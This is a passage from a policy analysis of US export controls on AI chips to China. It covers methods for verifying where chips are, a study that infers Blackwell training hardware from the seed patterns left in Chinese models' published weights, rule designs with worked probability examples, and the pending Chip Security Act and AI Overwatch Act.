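CSET's *Tracking AI Chips* (2026), by Jacob Feldgoise, Kyle Miller and Hanna Dohmen, compares inspection with other ways of locating exported chips. Feldgoise described the results to Tavenner. The study covers five categories of method:

- physical inspections
- mail-in inspections, in which the owner presumably sends chips to the checker
- video inspections
- inventory management tools
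- geolocation, which includes GPS, clues from the surrounding network, and timing a chip's replies

CSET judged each method by whether it was verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable. Only physical inspection and timing met all four criteria. The others fell short on security, and some also on verifiability or accuracy. With video, for example, an auditor can direct the person holding the camera, but Avellar and Grunewald warn that the owner could stage the scene or use AI to fake the feed. CSET recommends that BIS initially let companies use any method that meets all four criteria, which for now means physical inspection or timing.

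To compare physical inspection with timing, the researchers simulated more than 10 million scenarios, modelling each method's cost and how many diverted chips it would be expected to detect. Timing detected at least as many diverted chips per dollar as physical inspection in every scenario.

To see roughly what this result depends on, suppose that a visit costs $20,000 (a guess) and that both methods find every chip missing from a declared site. Avellar and Grunewald estimate that the landmark servers for timing cost $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year.

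| Declared sites | One visit to each site | Landmark servers for a year |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | $1 million | $2.5–12.5 million |
| 500 | $10 million | $2.5–12.5 million |
| 5,000 | $100 million | $2.5–12.5 million |

Inspection costs rise with every site, while the same landmarks can time more chips at little extra cost. The landmarks can also time chips every week, whereas the table includes the cost of only one visit a year. On these assumptions, inspection would still be cheaper if there were few enough sites. CSET found no scenario in which inspection was cheaper, so its scenarios presumably involved more sites, more expensive visits or cheaper landmarks.

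Feldgoise acknowledges that timing has serious limitations and recommends physical inspections as a supplement, especially for following up.

CSET's result doesn't apply to approved chips inside China. Timing can't distinguish one Shenzhen building from another, so at any price it would fail to detect a licensed company there selling its H200s to a neighbour. An inspector could discover that the chips were gone. If the ten or so licensed companies had 50 sites between them, visiting each site once a year would cost about $1 million at $20,000 a visit. The cost would matter much less than whether the Chinese ministry allowed the visits, how much notice it gave, and whether inspectors could query the chips.

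Hong Kong would be a good place to start, since BIS has an officer there. An inspector could count the crates of H200s reportedly stored in the city, open some at random and check the serial numbers against the licences.

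## Reading chip types from published AI models

An American inspector needs China's permission to enter a Chinese data centre, but anyone can download the weights of many Chinese AI models. Weights are the billions of numbers that determine how a model turns an input into an output, and some of them keep traces of the type of chip that first generated them. In Unemployment Labs' *Top Chinese Frontier AI Models Carry the Fingerprint of Export-Controlled NVIDIA Blackwell* (November 12, 2026), former OpenAI researcher Will DePue used these traces to identify chip types. Six recent models from four Chinese companies matched types of Blackwell chip that need a US licence for export to China.

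US officials and journalists had already accused two of the companies, DeepSeek and Moonshot AI, of using Blackwell chips, but had published no technical evidence. DePue's study provides some, and other researchers can check it because the models are public.

### Why the starting values depend on the chip

Each of a model's weights needs a starting value before training can adjust it. Developers get these values from a pseudorandom number generator, which starts from a number called the seed. Its output looks random, but the same seed and settings always produce the same numbers.

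To fill billions of weights quickly, a GPU divides the work among many parallel threads, each of which produces its own sequence of numbers. DePue studied how this works in PyTorch, which Emergent's *Six Chinese AI Models Show Blackwell GPU Fingerprints* describes as the software framework behind most major models. For a large block of weights, PyTorch uses 2,048 threads for every streaming multiprocessor (SM) on the chip, so a chip with more SMs uses more threads.

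The number of threads determines where each number goes. Owen (2026), in *What the Blackwell fingerprint in Chinese AI models means*, compares the threads to a team of writers filling a long row of boxes. With 48 writers, the first fills boxes 1, 49 and 97. With 40, the same writer puts the same numbers in boxes 1, 41 and 81. Only the first 40 boxes have the same contents either way, which is about 6 per cent of the row in the study's version of the example.

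The rule behind the example is simple. With T threads, and counting positions from zero:

- the thread that fills position p is the remainder of p ÷ T
- the number it puts there comes from place ⌊p ÷ T⌋ in its sequence, also counting from zero

An H200 has 132 SMs, so T is 132 × 2,048, or 270,336. A B200 has 148 SMs, so T is 303,104. If both chips start from the same seed, they will generate the same first 270,336 weights in a block and, apart from coincidences, different weights after that. In a block of 500 million weights, about 0.05 per cent would be the same. A block of 270,336 weights or fewer would be identical on both chips, so it could not be used to tell which one the developer used.

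### Finding the pattern after training

Training overwrites most of the starting values but barely changes some. A language model has a table with a row of numbers for each token, which is a word, part of a word or other symbol. Developers usually reserve some tokens for later use. If a reserved token never occurs in the training data, its row can keep its starting values almost exactly.

Even the weights that training changes keep a "weak but measurable relationship" to their starting values, according to the study. A weak relationship can be detected if there are many weights to compare. A correlation of r between two sets of n numbers is roughly r × √n standard deviations (sigma) above what unrelated numbers would give. For example, a correlation of 0.01 across 25 million weights is about 0.01 × 5,000, or 50 sigma.

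DePue knew neither the seeds nor, for most models, the chips, so he had to search for them:

1. Choose a possible seed and a possible number of threads.
2. Work out the starting values that this combination would produce, and where each would go.
3. Compare them with the published weights.
4. Repeat for other combinations and keep the best match.
5. Test that combination, without adjusting it, on weights that played no part in the search.

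If the seed is right but the thread count is wrong, nearly all the numbers end up in the wrong places and the correlation disappears. A strong correlation therefore identifies both the seed and the thread count, and dividing the thread count by 2,048 gives the number of SMs.

The search covered about 6 trillion combinations, so some unrelated combination is bound to match fairly well by luck. A standard approximation for the best of N chance results is √(2 ln N) sigma, which is 7.7 for 6 trillion and agrees with the study's figure of about 8. For the six Blackwell models, the strongest evidence ranged from 49 to 1,385 sigma, and the weakest test Unemployment Labs reported was 20 sigma. Luck can't explain these results, but they would be just as strong if some other hardware arranged the numbers in the same way.

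DePue recovered the seeds without a developer's help, while earlier proposals to use seeds for verification relied on it. In 2023 Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud proposed that a developer commit to its random seed in advance, as part of a procedure for proving what data and computing power went into a model.

### Which models matched

The table shows when each company's models changed from Hopper to Blackwell.

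| Company | Latest model that matched Hopper | Models that matched Blackwell | SMs |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | DeepSeek-V3 (December 2024) | V4-Flash (April 2026) | 148 |
| | | V4-Pro (April 2026) | 152 |
| Moonshot AI | Kimi K2.5 (January 2026) | Kimi K3 (July 2026) | 152 |
| | | Kimi K3.1-Pro (November 2026) | 152 |
| MiniMax | M2.7 (April 2026) | M3 (June 2026) | 148 |
| Ant Group | Ling-3.0-flash (August 2026) | Ling-3.1-flash (October 2026) | 152 |

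The B200 and B300 have 148 SMs, and the versions in Nvidia's GB200 and GB300 systems have 152. The method can't separate the B200 from the B300, or the GB200 from the GB300.

The six models may not come from six separate training runs. Kimi K3.1-Pro has the same seed as K3, so Moonshot may have made it by training K3 further. The dates also show only when a company published a model, so DeepSeek could have started using Blackwell chips at almost any point in the 16 months between V3 and V4.

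Another Moonshot model, Kimi K2.7-Code, came out six weeks before K3. Most of it descends from weights that match Hopper, but a small part matches the B200 or B300. Moonshot presumably added that part later, on a newer chip. If so, Moonshot had access to two kinds of Blackwell hardware by the summer of 2026, because K3 matches the other kind, which has 152 SMs.

Other Chinese companies showed no such change. The newest models that DePue could read from Alibaba, Zhipu, Tencent, Xiaomi and StepFun all match Hopper. He found no sign of Nvidia hardware in LongCat-2.0, which Meituan says it trained entirely on other specialised AI chips. That result is consistent with Meituan's account but doesn't prove it, because the search can only find seeds that it tries and only looks for one program's way of arranging the numbers.

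### How well the method has held up

Developers had publicly named the hardware used for 24 of the models DePue tested, and his results agreed with all 24 disclosures. One of these models was Nvidia's Nemotron-3 Ultra, which matches a chip with 152 SMs. Nvidia's technical report names the GB200 for one phase of that model's training.

Twenty-four correct answers out of 24 still leave some room for error, because a method that is wrong 12 per cent of the time would get them all right about once in 20 attempts. Developers normally disclose the chips they train on, whereas the method detects the chip that generated the starting values. Since the two agree in all 24 cases, developers probably tend to start a model on the same kind of chip that they use to train it.

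*Шесть нейросетей выдали тайну, которую их разработчики предпочли не раскрывать* (Antipov, 2026), a Russian news report, describes how DePue also tried to recreate the starting values on real chips. For DeepSeek-V4-Flash, DePue ran standard PyTorch on a B300 and compared 469 rows of weights. The correlation was above 0.99 in 461 rows, and every bit matched in 445. An H100 could not reproduce the values. For Kimi K3, only 13 rows had survived training well enough to use, and a GB200 reproduced all of them.

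These tests show that a Blackwell chip would have produced the values, but another chip might produce them too. The only alternative DePue identified is AMD's MI300X. Its owner can configure it to use 148 or 152 of its processing units, and DePue confirmed that it then arranges the numbers as a Blackwell chip does.

To distinguish Nvidia chips from AMD chips, he looked at tiny differences in how they perform one calculation. In DeepSeek-V4-Flash, he found 377 values for which the two give different results. The published weights matched Nvidia's result in 363 cases and AMD's in none, which firmly rules out AMD for that model.

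The same test was inconclusive for the other five models, including Kimi K3. According to the study, AMD chips are very unlikely for these models, because a developer would have had to configure a whole cluster unusually for no obvious reason. This argument is reasonable, but it depends on how engineers normally behave. If it is wrong, the legal position might also change. The MI300X needs a US licence for China, but it computes about as fast as AMD's MI325X and has slower memory, so it would probably qualify for the same case-by-case review as the H200.

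### Estimating the size of the clusters

The starting values reveal the type of chip and nothing about how many a company had. DePue estimated the numbers separately, on the assumption that each company trained its model on the type of chip that generated the starting values:

chips = 6 × active parameters × training tokens ÷ (speed of one chip × 35% × length of the run)

Active parameters are the weights a model uses for each token. In practice, a chip is likely to reach 35 per cent of its theoretical speed. The study assumes that most runs lasted two to three months.

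| Model | Fewest chips | Best estimate | Most chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 1,000 | 2,000 to 3,000 | 8,000 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 750 | 2,000 to 2,500 | 6,000 |
| Ling-3.1-flash | 400 | 1,100 to 1,650 | 6,500 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 250 | 1,000 to 1,500 | 4,500 |
| MiniMax-M3 | 200 | 500 to 600 | 2,000 |

A made-up example shows why the ranges are so wide. Suppose a developer trains a model with 40 billion active parameters on 30 trillion tokens, which takes about 7.2 × 10^24 operations. A Blackwell chip with an 8-bit speed of 4,500 TFLOPS would do about 10^22 operations in 75 days at 35 per cent of full speed, so the developer would need about 700 chips. With 16-bit arithmetic, which is half as fast, it would need 1,400. Outsiders often don't know which arithmetic a company used or how long the run took. They don't always know the number of tokens either. According to Emergent, DeepSeek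 published its figures, but DePue had to estimate those of the other companies.

The formula works well on DeepSeek-V3, giving 2,000 to 2,500 chips when DeepSeek disclosed 2,048. But this is only one check, and DeepSeek has been unusually open.

The best estimates in the table add up to between 6,600 and 9,250 chips. Four days after the study came out, Antipov gave a total of about 12,000, with a range of 7,000 to 22,000, including about 4,500 for Kimi K3. DePue therefore seems to have revised his figures upwards, and he acknowledges that they are not very reliable. At the study's price of about $70,000 per chip, which includes the rest of the system, 12,000 chips would cost about $840 million.

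### Where the chips were

A B200 in Malaysia and a B200 in Beijing produce identical starting values from the same seed, so the match doesn't show whether a company smuggled its chips or rented them in another country. Renting them abroad was generally lawful before the November 2026 rule on remote access. Unemployment Labs says its findings don't establish where the chips were, how the companies got access to them or whether anyone violated export controls.

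The estimated number of chips doesn't show whether they were smuggled or used abroad either. The study cites a Wall Street Journal report that about 36,000 Blackwell chips were being installed in Malaysia for ByteDance's use. That is three times the higher estimate of what all five training runs would need, so a single foreign site could have supplied them. Smugglers could also have supplied enough, if the larger estimates of smuggling are right.

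Finding out where the chips were requires combining the match with other evidence, which differs between companies. In *China's Moonshot AI reportedly used Nvidia Blackwell chips for training Kimi K3*, Ferreira (2026) reported in July that White House adviser Michael Kratsios said Moonshot had acquired GB300 servers and had also used GB300s in Thailand. The 152-SM match for Kimi K3 fits that account, which was public almost four months before the study. But it fits the servers in Thailand just as well as any that Moonshot may have had in China. If the company generated K3's starting values in Thailand, the model is not evidence that an unapproved chip reached China.

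For DeepSeek, the outside evidence points more towards smuggling. The Information reported in December 2025 that the company had built its new model with thousands of chips that smugglers had dismantled abroad and brought into China, according to China Money Network's *China's AI Ambitions Test US Curbs on Nvidia Chips* (2026). In February 2026 a senior US official said DeepSeek had trained its forthcoming model on Blackwell chips, according to the Indian newspaper Deccan Herald. DePue's result for the V4 models supports both reports on the type of chip, and his estimate of a few thousand chips for the two models roughly matches the number The Information reported. The claim that the chips were in China still depends on unnamed sources.

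A company could also have generated the starting values on one kind of chip and trained the model on another. The 24 known cases suggest that this is uncommon, but Kimi K2.7-Code contains parts from different hardware.

### Replies and attempts to reproduce the study

Neither the four companies nor Nvidia seems to have responded publicly to the study. DeepSeek did not respond to The Information's request for comment on the earlier smuggling report. Nvidia said at the time that it had seen no evidence of such smuggling and that it "seems far-fetched". Jensen Huang's admission to senators in December 2026 makes that reply look weaker.

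Many news reports went further than the study. Barmann (2026) stated training as fact in its headline, *Leading Chinese AI Models Were Trained on Nvidia Chips*, and Tom's Hardware's *Researchers allege DeepSeek, Kimi, and other Chinese AI models were trained* called the study "strong evidence" that the companies had used Blackwell chips for training. TechCrunch was more careful about the legal question. A Ukrainian version of its article, *Забороненічіпи Nvidia стоять за найпотужнішими моделями штучного інтелекту в Китаї* (Сизов, 2026), notes that the chips might have been in an offshore data centre and that the companies hadn't necessarily broken any export law. The study's own wording contributed to the confusion, because its summary says the match supports but doesn't prove the idea that the models were trained on Blackwell chips, while its list of findings describes the six models as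 "Blackwell-trained".

Nobody appears to have reproduced the whole study. In mid-November Antipov wrote that there was still no independent confirmation of all the findings. DePue has published code and samples of the weights so that others can repeat some of the tests. Repeating the last step should be cheap, because a researcher who has the recovered seed needs only to rent a B300 briefly, generate the starting values and compare them with DeepSeek's public files. A more demanding test would be for another group to write its own search and apply it to models whose hardware it doesn't know in advance.

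### Telling approved chips from unapproved ones

The method is almost useless for the chips that the United States now licenses for China. The H800, the H200 and the SXM version of the H100 all have 132 SMs, so they arrange the starting values identically. DePue could identify the H800 as the chip behind some older models only because the developers had disclosed it. When a new Alibaba or Tencent model matches Hopper, the company may have used H200s bought under licence, H800s from before October 2023, smuggled H100s, or chips rented abroad.

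The method is much better at separating chips with different numbers of SMs. The study gives no figures for two of the chips in the table. Their rows are inferred from the chips' specifications, assuming that PyTorch would also use 2,048 threads per SM on them.

| Chip | SMs | Threads | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| H20 | 78 | 159,744 | Inferred: 41 per cent fewer cores than the H100 |
| H100 SXM, H200, H800 | 132 | 270,336 | The study |
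| B200, B300 | 148 | 303,104 | The study |
| GB200, GB300 | 152 | 311,296 | The study |
| Single-die Blackwell, such as the B30A | about 74–80 | about 152,000–164,000 | Inferred: half of a two-die chip |

Nobody has tested a single-die Blackwell, because Nvidia has never sold the B30A. The B200's 148 SMs are split evenly between two dies, so a chip with one such die would have 74. Nvidia might enable a few more, but even a Blackwell Ultra die with all 80 SMs enabled would give only 163,840 threads, far fewer than the B200's 303,104. A model started on a B30A should therefore be easy to tell from one started on a B200, if enough of the starting values survive.

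It might be harder to tell a B30A from an H20. If Nvidia enabled 78 SMs on the B30A, the two chips would have the same number of threads. Small differences in arithmetic, like those that separated Nvidia chips from AMD chips, might then distinguish them, but nobody outside Nvidia can know whether they would without a B30A to test.

The method also wouldn't detect a change in a B30A's speed. The arrangement of the starting values depends on how many SMs the chip has, not on how fast each one works. If Nvidia used firmware to slow the chip's 4-bit arithmetic and a buyer later removed the limit, the starting values would look the same before and after.

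A match with a B30A would be weaker evidence than a match with a B200. As the AMD case shows, a chip can run with some of its processing units unused, so a larger chip might pass for a smaller one. A company with both kinds of chip could also start a model on an approved B30A and then train it on unapproved B200s. The published weights would match the B30A even though the B200s did nearly all the computation.

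The method also works only when a developer publishes its model's weights, and it can't detect chips that only run finished models, because they leave no trace in the weights. The US official who accused DeepSeek in February expected the company to remove technical signs of its American chips before releasing the model. DeepSeek evidently left in the sign this method detects, perhaps because it didn't know the sign was there. Developers have been able to learn about it since November, so the method will probably be more reliable for models that are already public than for future ones.

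## Designing export rules around what can be checked

The people who write export rules decide how much a checker will have to prove, because a finding that proves a breach of one rule can prove almost nothing under another.

### Four ways to write the rule

The United States has used or considered four main designs. It could ban a whole generation of chips, set a performance limit, license sales of named models to named buyers up to a maximum quantity, or keep the chips out of China and let Chinese companies rent time on them.

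| Design | What a checker must prove | Most useful checks | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban on a generation | A chip in China belongs to that generation | Appearance, signed replies, number of SMs | Finding the chip |
| Performance limit | A chip in China can exceed the limit | Speed tests, design documents | An owner can make a fast chip run slowly |
| Named models and buyers, with a cap | The model, the owner or the quantity is wrong | Chip registry, sales records, inspections | Much of the evidence is in China |
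| Remote access only | A controlled chip is in China, or an unlicensed company is using one abroad | Timed replies, customer records | The real customer may hide behind another company |

A ban on a generation of chips requires the least proof from a checker. A photograph of a GB300 rack may be enough to show a violation. But because Chinese companies may buy some Blackwell workstation cards, lawmakers have to specify which Blackwell chips are banned. If they use a speed threshold to do this, the ban becomes partly a performance limit.

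A performance limit covers every company's products, including ones nobody has designed yet. But a manufacturer can build a chip that falls just within the limit, as Nvidia did several times. Anyone checking chips then has to tell the slower, permitted version from the faster, banned one.

Under the January 2026 policy, a checker who finds an H200 must establish who owns it, whether that owner has a licence, and whether the chip came from the licensed shipment. This is the hardest design to check. But it lets BIS choose the buyers, and a large internet company with a lot to lose may follow the licence terms even if nobody can easily verify that it does.

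If Chinese companies could use Blackwell chips only in other countries, any data-centre Blackwell in China would again be a breach. Timing the chips' replies to a server could confirm that those installed in Malaysia, for example, were still there. The data centre could cut off a customer the same day, but nobody can recall an H200 once it is in Shenzhen. However, a Chinese company could rent the chips through a firm registered in Singapore, and checking the chips would not reveal who was using them.

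Rules on remote access also affect what investigators can infer from published models. A Blackwell match in a Chinese model released in 2026 may only mean that the company lawfully rented chips abroad. If every such rental needed a licence, a company without one couldn't give that explanation for a new match. It would probably have broken either the remote access rule or the export rule, and investigators could open a case without knowing where the chips were. They would still have to show that the company started the model after the licence requirement took effect.

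A rule can be easy to check and still be bad. A ban on every American AI chip would be simpler to verify than any of these designs, but it would end a legal trade worth billions of dollars. Governments also keep some laws they can only partly enforce, because most large companies obey them anyway. Being easy to check matters most when a rule achieves its purpose only if nearly everyone complies, or when the likely violators are small firms with little to lose.

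### What the volume cap adds

Of all the conditions on H200 sales, the cap at half of the exporter's US shipments is probably the easiest to verify. BIS can check it by comparing the exporter's US sales with its licences and customs declarations, without inspecting sites in China.

The cap is much weaker as a limit on Chinese computing power. It rises with American demand, so if US customers buy twice as many H200s, China is allowed to buy twice as many too. Each new product that qualifies also gets its own cap, which adds to the total. A limit on the total TPP exported in a year would avoid both problems, and BIS could check it with the same records. But BIS would then have to decide how much computing power China should have, which the current formula doesn't require.

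The cap also counts only declared exports, so BIS could enforce it perfectly and still underestimate the total TPP reaching China. A B300 has about three and a half times the TPP of an H200, so 50,000 smuggled B300s would add as much uncounted TPP as more than 170,000 licensed H200s.

A cap also limits the number of approved chips among which unapproved ones can be hidden, though this effect may be unintended.

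### A worked example

Suppose China has 500,000 data-centre Blackwell chips (an invented figure). Under a total ban, all of them would be there unlawfully, so an investigator who found one would immediately have evidence of a breach.

Now suppose the United States had licensed a cut-down Blackwell, and that 450,000 of the 500,000 chips were approved and 50,000 were not. An investigator who came across one at random, and knew only that it was a Blackwell, would have found an unapproved chip with probability

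50,000 ÷ (450,000 + 50,000) = 10%

The number of unapproved chips in China has not changed, but a sighting is now much weaker evidence that a chip is unapproved. The investigator would have to look into ten sightings, on average, to find one unapproved chip.

A reliable identity check restores most of the evidence that a sighting alone no longer provides. Suppose the check correctly flags 99 per cent of unapproved chips and wrongly flags 1 per cent of approved ones, perhaps because the registry is out of date or a repair has changed the chip's measurements. Among 1,000 randomly chosen chips, about 100 are unapproved, and the check flags 99 of them, along with 9 of the 900 approved chips. So 99 of the 108 flagged chips, or 92 per cent, are unapproved, compared with only one of the 892 that pass.

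In general, if p is the share of unapproved chips, s the share of those that the check flags, and f the share of approved chips that it wrongly flags, then a flagged chip is unapproved with probability

ps ÷ (ps + (1 − p)f)

The table keeps the number of unapproved chips at 50,000 and changes the number of approved ones.

| Approved chips | Probability before a check | After a flag, if f = 1% | After a flag, if f = 0.1% |
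|---|---|---|---|
| None (total ban) | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 50,000 | 50% | 99% | 99.9% |
| 450,000 | 10% | 92% | 99% |
| 950,000 | 5% | 84% | 98% |

When most chips are approved, false alarms make a flag less reliable than missed chips do. With 450,000 approved chips, a flagged chip would still be 85 per cent likely to be unapproved even if the check missed half of the unapproved ones. If the check instead wrongly flagged 10 per cent of approved chips, that probability would fall to 52 per cent. Keeping the registry accurate is therefore about as important as protecting the chip's secret key.

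The calculation assumes that the investigator can run the check. Someone with a photograph of a server room, or a leaked invoice that lists only "Blackwell", has no chip to test, and the owner of a smuggled chip won't volunteer a signed reply. In such cases the probability stays at 10 per cent unless other evidence changes it.

The chip's location can provide that evidence. Suppose, again with invented figures, that 80 per cent of unapproved chips but only 2 per cent of approved ones are outside the buildings that licensed buyers have declared. A Blackwell found outside a declared building would then have an 82 per cent probability of being unapproved (0.08 ÷ (0.08 + 0.018)), before anyone had identified the variant.

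BIS could go further and require every licence to keep approved chips in declared buildings. Any data-centre Blackwell found elsewhere in China would then be evidence of a breach, whichever variant it was. Outside those buildings, the rule would have much of the simplicity of a total ban. Inspectors and the registry would still have to check that the chips at the few declared addresses were approved ones.

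BIS could also refuse to license any variant that is hard to recognise. It might require an approved chip to have a different number of dies or SMs from every unapproved one, and a certificate that names the exact product. The H200 would fail this test because it shares its SM count and design name with the H100. A single-die Blackwell such as the B30A would pass more easily, though its speed might still depend on firmware.

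### Do approved chips help smugglers?

People who oppose selling a cut-down Blackwell can use the example to argue that approved chips make unapproved ones harder to spot. Customs officers are used to seeing similar boxes, a neighbour's tip is weaker evidence, and a smuggler can claim to have bought from a licensed company. BIS must also process licences, screen buyers and follow up false alarms with the same staff who look for smugglers.

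People who favour sales reply that a company with a legal supplier has less reason to pay a smuggler. An illegal chip costs more, comes without a warranty and puts the buyer at risk of losing access to other American goods. If many customers switch to legal chips, the 50,000 unapproved chips in the example might fall to 20,000. Legal sales can reduce smuggling in this way and still provide cover for the smuggling that remains. The share of unapproved chips would fall to about 4 per cent, so each sighting would be even weaker evidence of smuggling.

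The H200 is the only recent test of whether legal sales give cover to smuggling, and it is a poor one. Legal sales do give cover to smuggled H200s, since finding one in China no longer proves much, but not to Blackwell chips, which were as recognisable as before. Nobody has publicly identified a case in which a smuggler escaped because H200 sales had become legal. Few such cases would be public yet, since the Texas smuggling case came to light about seven months after the last shipment. The clearest problem so far is with the licensed buyers, two of which had empty offices.

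It is hard to say whether H200 licences have strained enforcement. They brought new applications and buyers to screen, but BIS was short of staff before it licensed any H200s.

The price of smuggled chips is the best available evidence on whether legal chips are replacing smuggled ones. If they were, the price of a smuggled H200 should fall towards the legal price. At the end of October 2026, mainland sellers were still asking more than 6 million yuan (about $860,000 at seven yuan to the dollar) for a server with eight H200s. Eight chips at the guessed legal price of $30,000 each would cost roughly $240,000, and the rest of the server accounts for only part of the difference.

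The high price doesn't refute the substitution argument, because the Chinese government kept most of the legal supply out of the mainland. Some middlemen may have been evading Beijing's import limits rather than American export rules. A fair test would need a period in which both governments allowed H200 sales to the mainland, with prices recorded before and after.

Even then, the H200 might not replace a smuggled Blackwell. Sellers were asking more than three times as much for a Blackwell server, so some buyers thought a newer chip was worth the extra money and risk. Chinese companies' orders for three million RTX PRO 5500 cards are better evidence for substitution, since they suggest that these companies will buy large numbers of weaker chips when the purchase is legal. But Nvidia could supply so few of the cards that the orders may have had no chance to affect smuggling.

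Another argument for legal sales is that better verification would let the United States permit more trade. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Chip Security Act* (2025), as introduced that May, anticipated "increased flexibility in export controls" and larger shipments to international partners. The H200 offers little support for this argument, because President Trump announced the sales five weeks before BIS added the laboratory test. The argument is more convincing for countries such as Malaysia, where timed replies work well.

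### The Chip Security Act

The Chip Security Act would require some form of checking for data-centre AI chips that leave the United States or move within or between foreign countries. Representative Bill Huizenga, a Michigan Republican, introduced it on May 15, 2025. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a revised version by 42 votes to 0 on March 26, 2026, according to Ripon Advance's *GOP members applaud committee action advancing Huizenga's Chip Security Act*. Huizenga then proposed adding it to the annual defence bill in the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*, dated June 28, 2026. The terms below come from that text, and negotiators may have changed some of them before releasing the final defence bill in December.

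The Commerce Department could choose among several mechanisms:

- **Audits:** periodic inspections or inventories at the buyer's approved site.
- **Company declarations:** periodic statements that all the chips are accounted for. They must come from a US-headquartered company, its subsidiary or another organisation that Commerce considers reliable. An American company would have to keep continuous control of the chips, including their repair and disposal.
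- **Timed replies:** location checks using a trusted landmark server and secure software or firmware.
- **Other methods:** anything else that can show "with significant confidence" that a chip hasn't illegally reached a country of concern.

The "attestations" in the bill are written assurances from companies, not cryptographic replies from chips. They would suit an American cloud company that runs its own data centre in Malaysia, but would be little use for a Malaysian reseller, which has no such control over the chips it sells. Commerce could set different requirements for different regions and companies, so it could accept a written assurance from the cloud company and demand timed replies from the reseller's customers.

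Commerce would have 210 days after the bill became law to tell Congress which mechanisms it planned to use, 270 days to propose regulations, and one year to issue final ones. If Trump signed the bill on December 31, 2026, the deadlines would fall in late July, late September and late December 2027.

The June text doesn't direct Commerce to require features that could hinder a chip's operation, such as a kill switch or geofencing, which makes a chip stop working outside a permitted area. But it doesn't forbid Commerce to require them under another law, and it leaves the department's existing enforcement powers unchanged. The same part of the text also means Commerce need not require any location check that involves new hardware. *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, a study by the Washington think tank CSIS, describes an earlier draft as prohibiting features that could disable a chip without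 due process.

According to Newsroom America, Bill Foster, the act's Democratic co-sponsor, plans to propose a law in 2027 that would go further. Advanced GPUs would need a licence to operate, and the licence would be verified before a chip could connect.

### How the text changed

The act has become more flexible since its introduction. The table compares the 2025 bill with the March 2026 committee version, which Rehman quotes at length.

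| Provision | May 2025 | March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Basic requirement | Every exported chip must have location verification | Every exported chip must have a mechanism that can reliably show whether somebody has illegally diverted it |
| Deadline | 180 days | One year |
| Reports of diversion or tampering | Required within 180 days | Required in a final rule within one year |
| Study of stronger mechanisms | Due after one year | Due after two years |
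| After that study | Commerce must require the mechanisms it considers appropriate, within two years | Commerce may require them, within two years |

A version of the act that the U.S. House of Representatives (2025) published in August 2025 already had the one-year deadline but still required location verification. By March 2026, a company could satisfy the act with audits alone if Commerce agreed. Rehman suspects that pressure from the semiconductor industry lengthened the deadlines and calculates that stronger mechanisms might not become mandatory until about four years after enactment.

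The June text is looser again in two places. The March version said the final rule had to require telling BIS when a mechanism couldn't confirm that a chip was where it should be, but the June version makes this optional. Commerce's recommendations to Congress would also limit what Commerce had to require. The 2025 bill had asked Commerce to study ways to verify what a chip was computing and ways to modify illegally acquired chips, but the June list includes neither.

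However, the June text expanded one of Commerce's powers. Both it and the 2025 text allow Commerce to keep a record of each exported chip's location and current user, which would amount to a chip registry. The 2025 text would have let Commerce demand this information only from companies with an export licence or other authorisation, while the June text would also let it ask designers, manufacturers, distributors and others who handle the chips. Rehman argues that the record should be compulsory, and it probably should be, because an audit or a timed reply is of limited use without a list of which chips to expect.

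The act would do little to detect the resale of approved chips within China. Its mechanisms have to show whether someone has illegally diverted a chip to a "destination of concern", a category that includes China. A licensed H200 in Shenzhen is already there legally, so checking which country it is in wouldn't reveal a sale to an unlicensed buyer in China. The registry power could help, but only if Commerce used it and the buyer reported honestly.

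Commerce could also waive the requirements if it concluded that they unduly burdened American competitiveness, that they were inconsistent with national security, and that its other powers couldn't deal with competition from foreign chips the rules didn't cover. It would have to give Congress 30 days' notice and a detailed numerical explanation.

### The AI Overwatch Act and the defence bill

The AI Overwatch Act concerns which chips the government may license. Tom's Hardware's *Congress wants veto power over Trump administration for AI chip exports* reports that the original proposal would have written into law performance limits at about the level of Nvidia's H20 and AMD's MI308, and let Congress veto licences for anything faster, including the H200. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill 42 to 2 on January 21, 2026, according to American Compass, a conservative think tank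 that supports it.

The version in the defence bill would bar sales of Blackwell-class chips to China and other countries of concern for at least 18 months. For other advanced chips, Congress would have 30 days to block a licence (Faisal, 2026, *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*). Chris McGuire, the former US official who criticised the H200 approvals, told Reuters that the legislation would also make Commerce require licences for remote access to AI chips (Shepardson and Freifeld, 2026, *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions*).

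The bill would therefore combine several of the designs. For at least 18 months, an inspector who found a data-centre Blackwell in China would not need to check whether it was an approved variant. The H200 would still require licences for named buyers, which Congress would also review. Congress might not be able to verify more than BIS does, because its members would have 30 days and would mostly be reading the same paperwork.

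If lawmakers defined "Blackwell-class" by a performance threshold, Nvidia might be able to design a Blackwell that fell below it, and the need to tell variants apart would return. A definition based on chip generation would cover cut-down Blackwells too, however slow they were.

An 18-month ban that began at the end of December 2026 would expire in June 2028, before the earliest date on which Trump has said he would allow Blackwell sales to China. The ban might therefore not affect his plan unless Congress extended it, but it would prevent him from allowing sales sooner. The Chip Security Act's final regulations would be due about six months before the ban ended, giving Commerce a little time to see how well the new checks worked before deciding on a Blackwell variant.

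The House published the negotiated defence bill, the *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), on December 8, 2026. It had not become law by December 9. Shepardson and Freifeld reported that the House could vote that week, and The Business Times, in *New export controls put on fast track after Jensen Huang hearing* (2026), expected Congress to pass the export controls within days. According to both reports, the bill includes the chip measures. Congress has passed a defence bill every year for more than half a century, so the measures have a better chance of passing in this bill than as separate bills.

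Semafor reported that the White House opposed all three chip measures during the year, including the MATCH Act, which covers chipmaking equipment. With White House support, Nvidia had persuaded Congress to remove a similar measure, the GAIN AI Act, from the previous defence bill. After Jensen Huang testified in early December, lawmakers in both parties became more willing to act.

### The case for and against the bills

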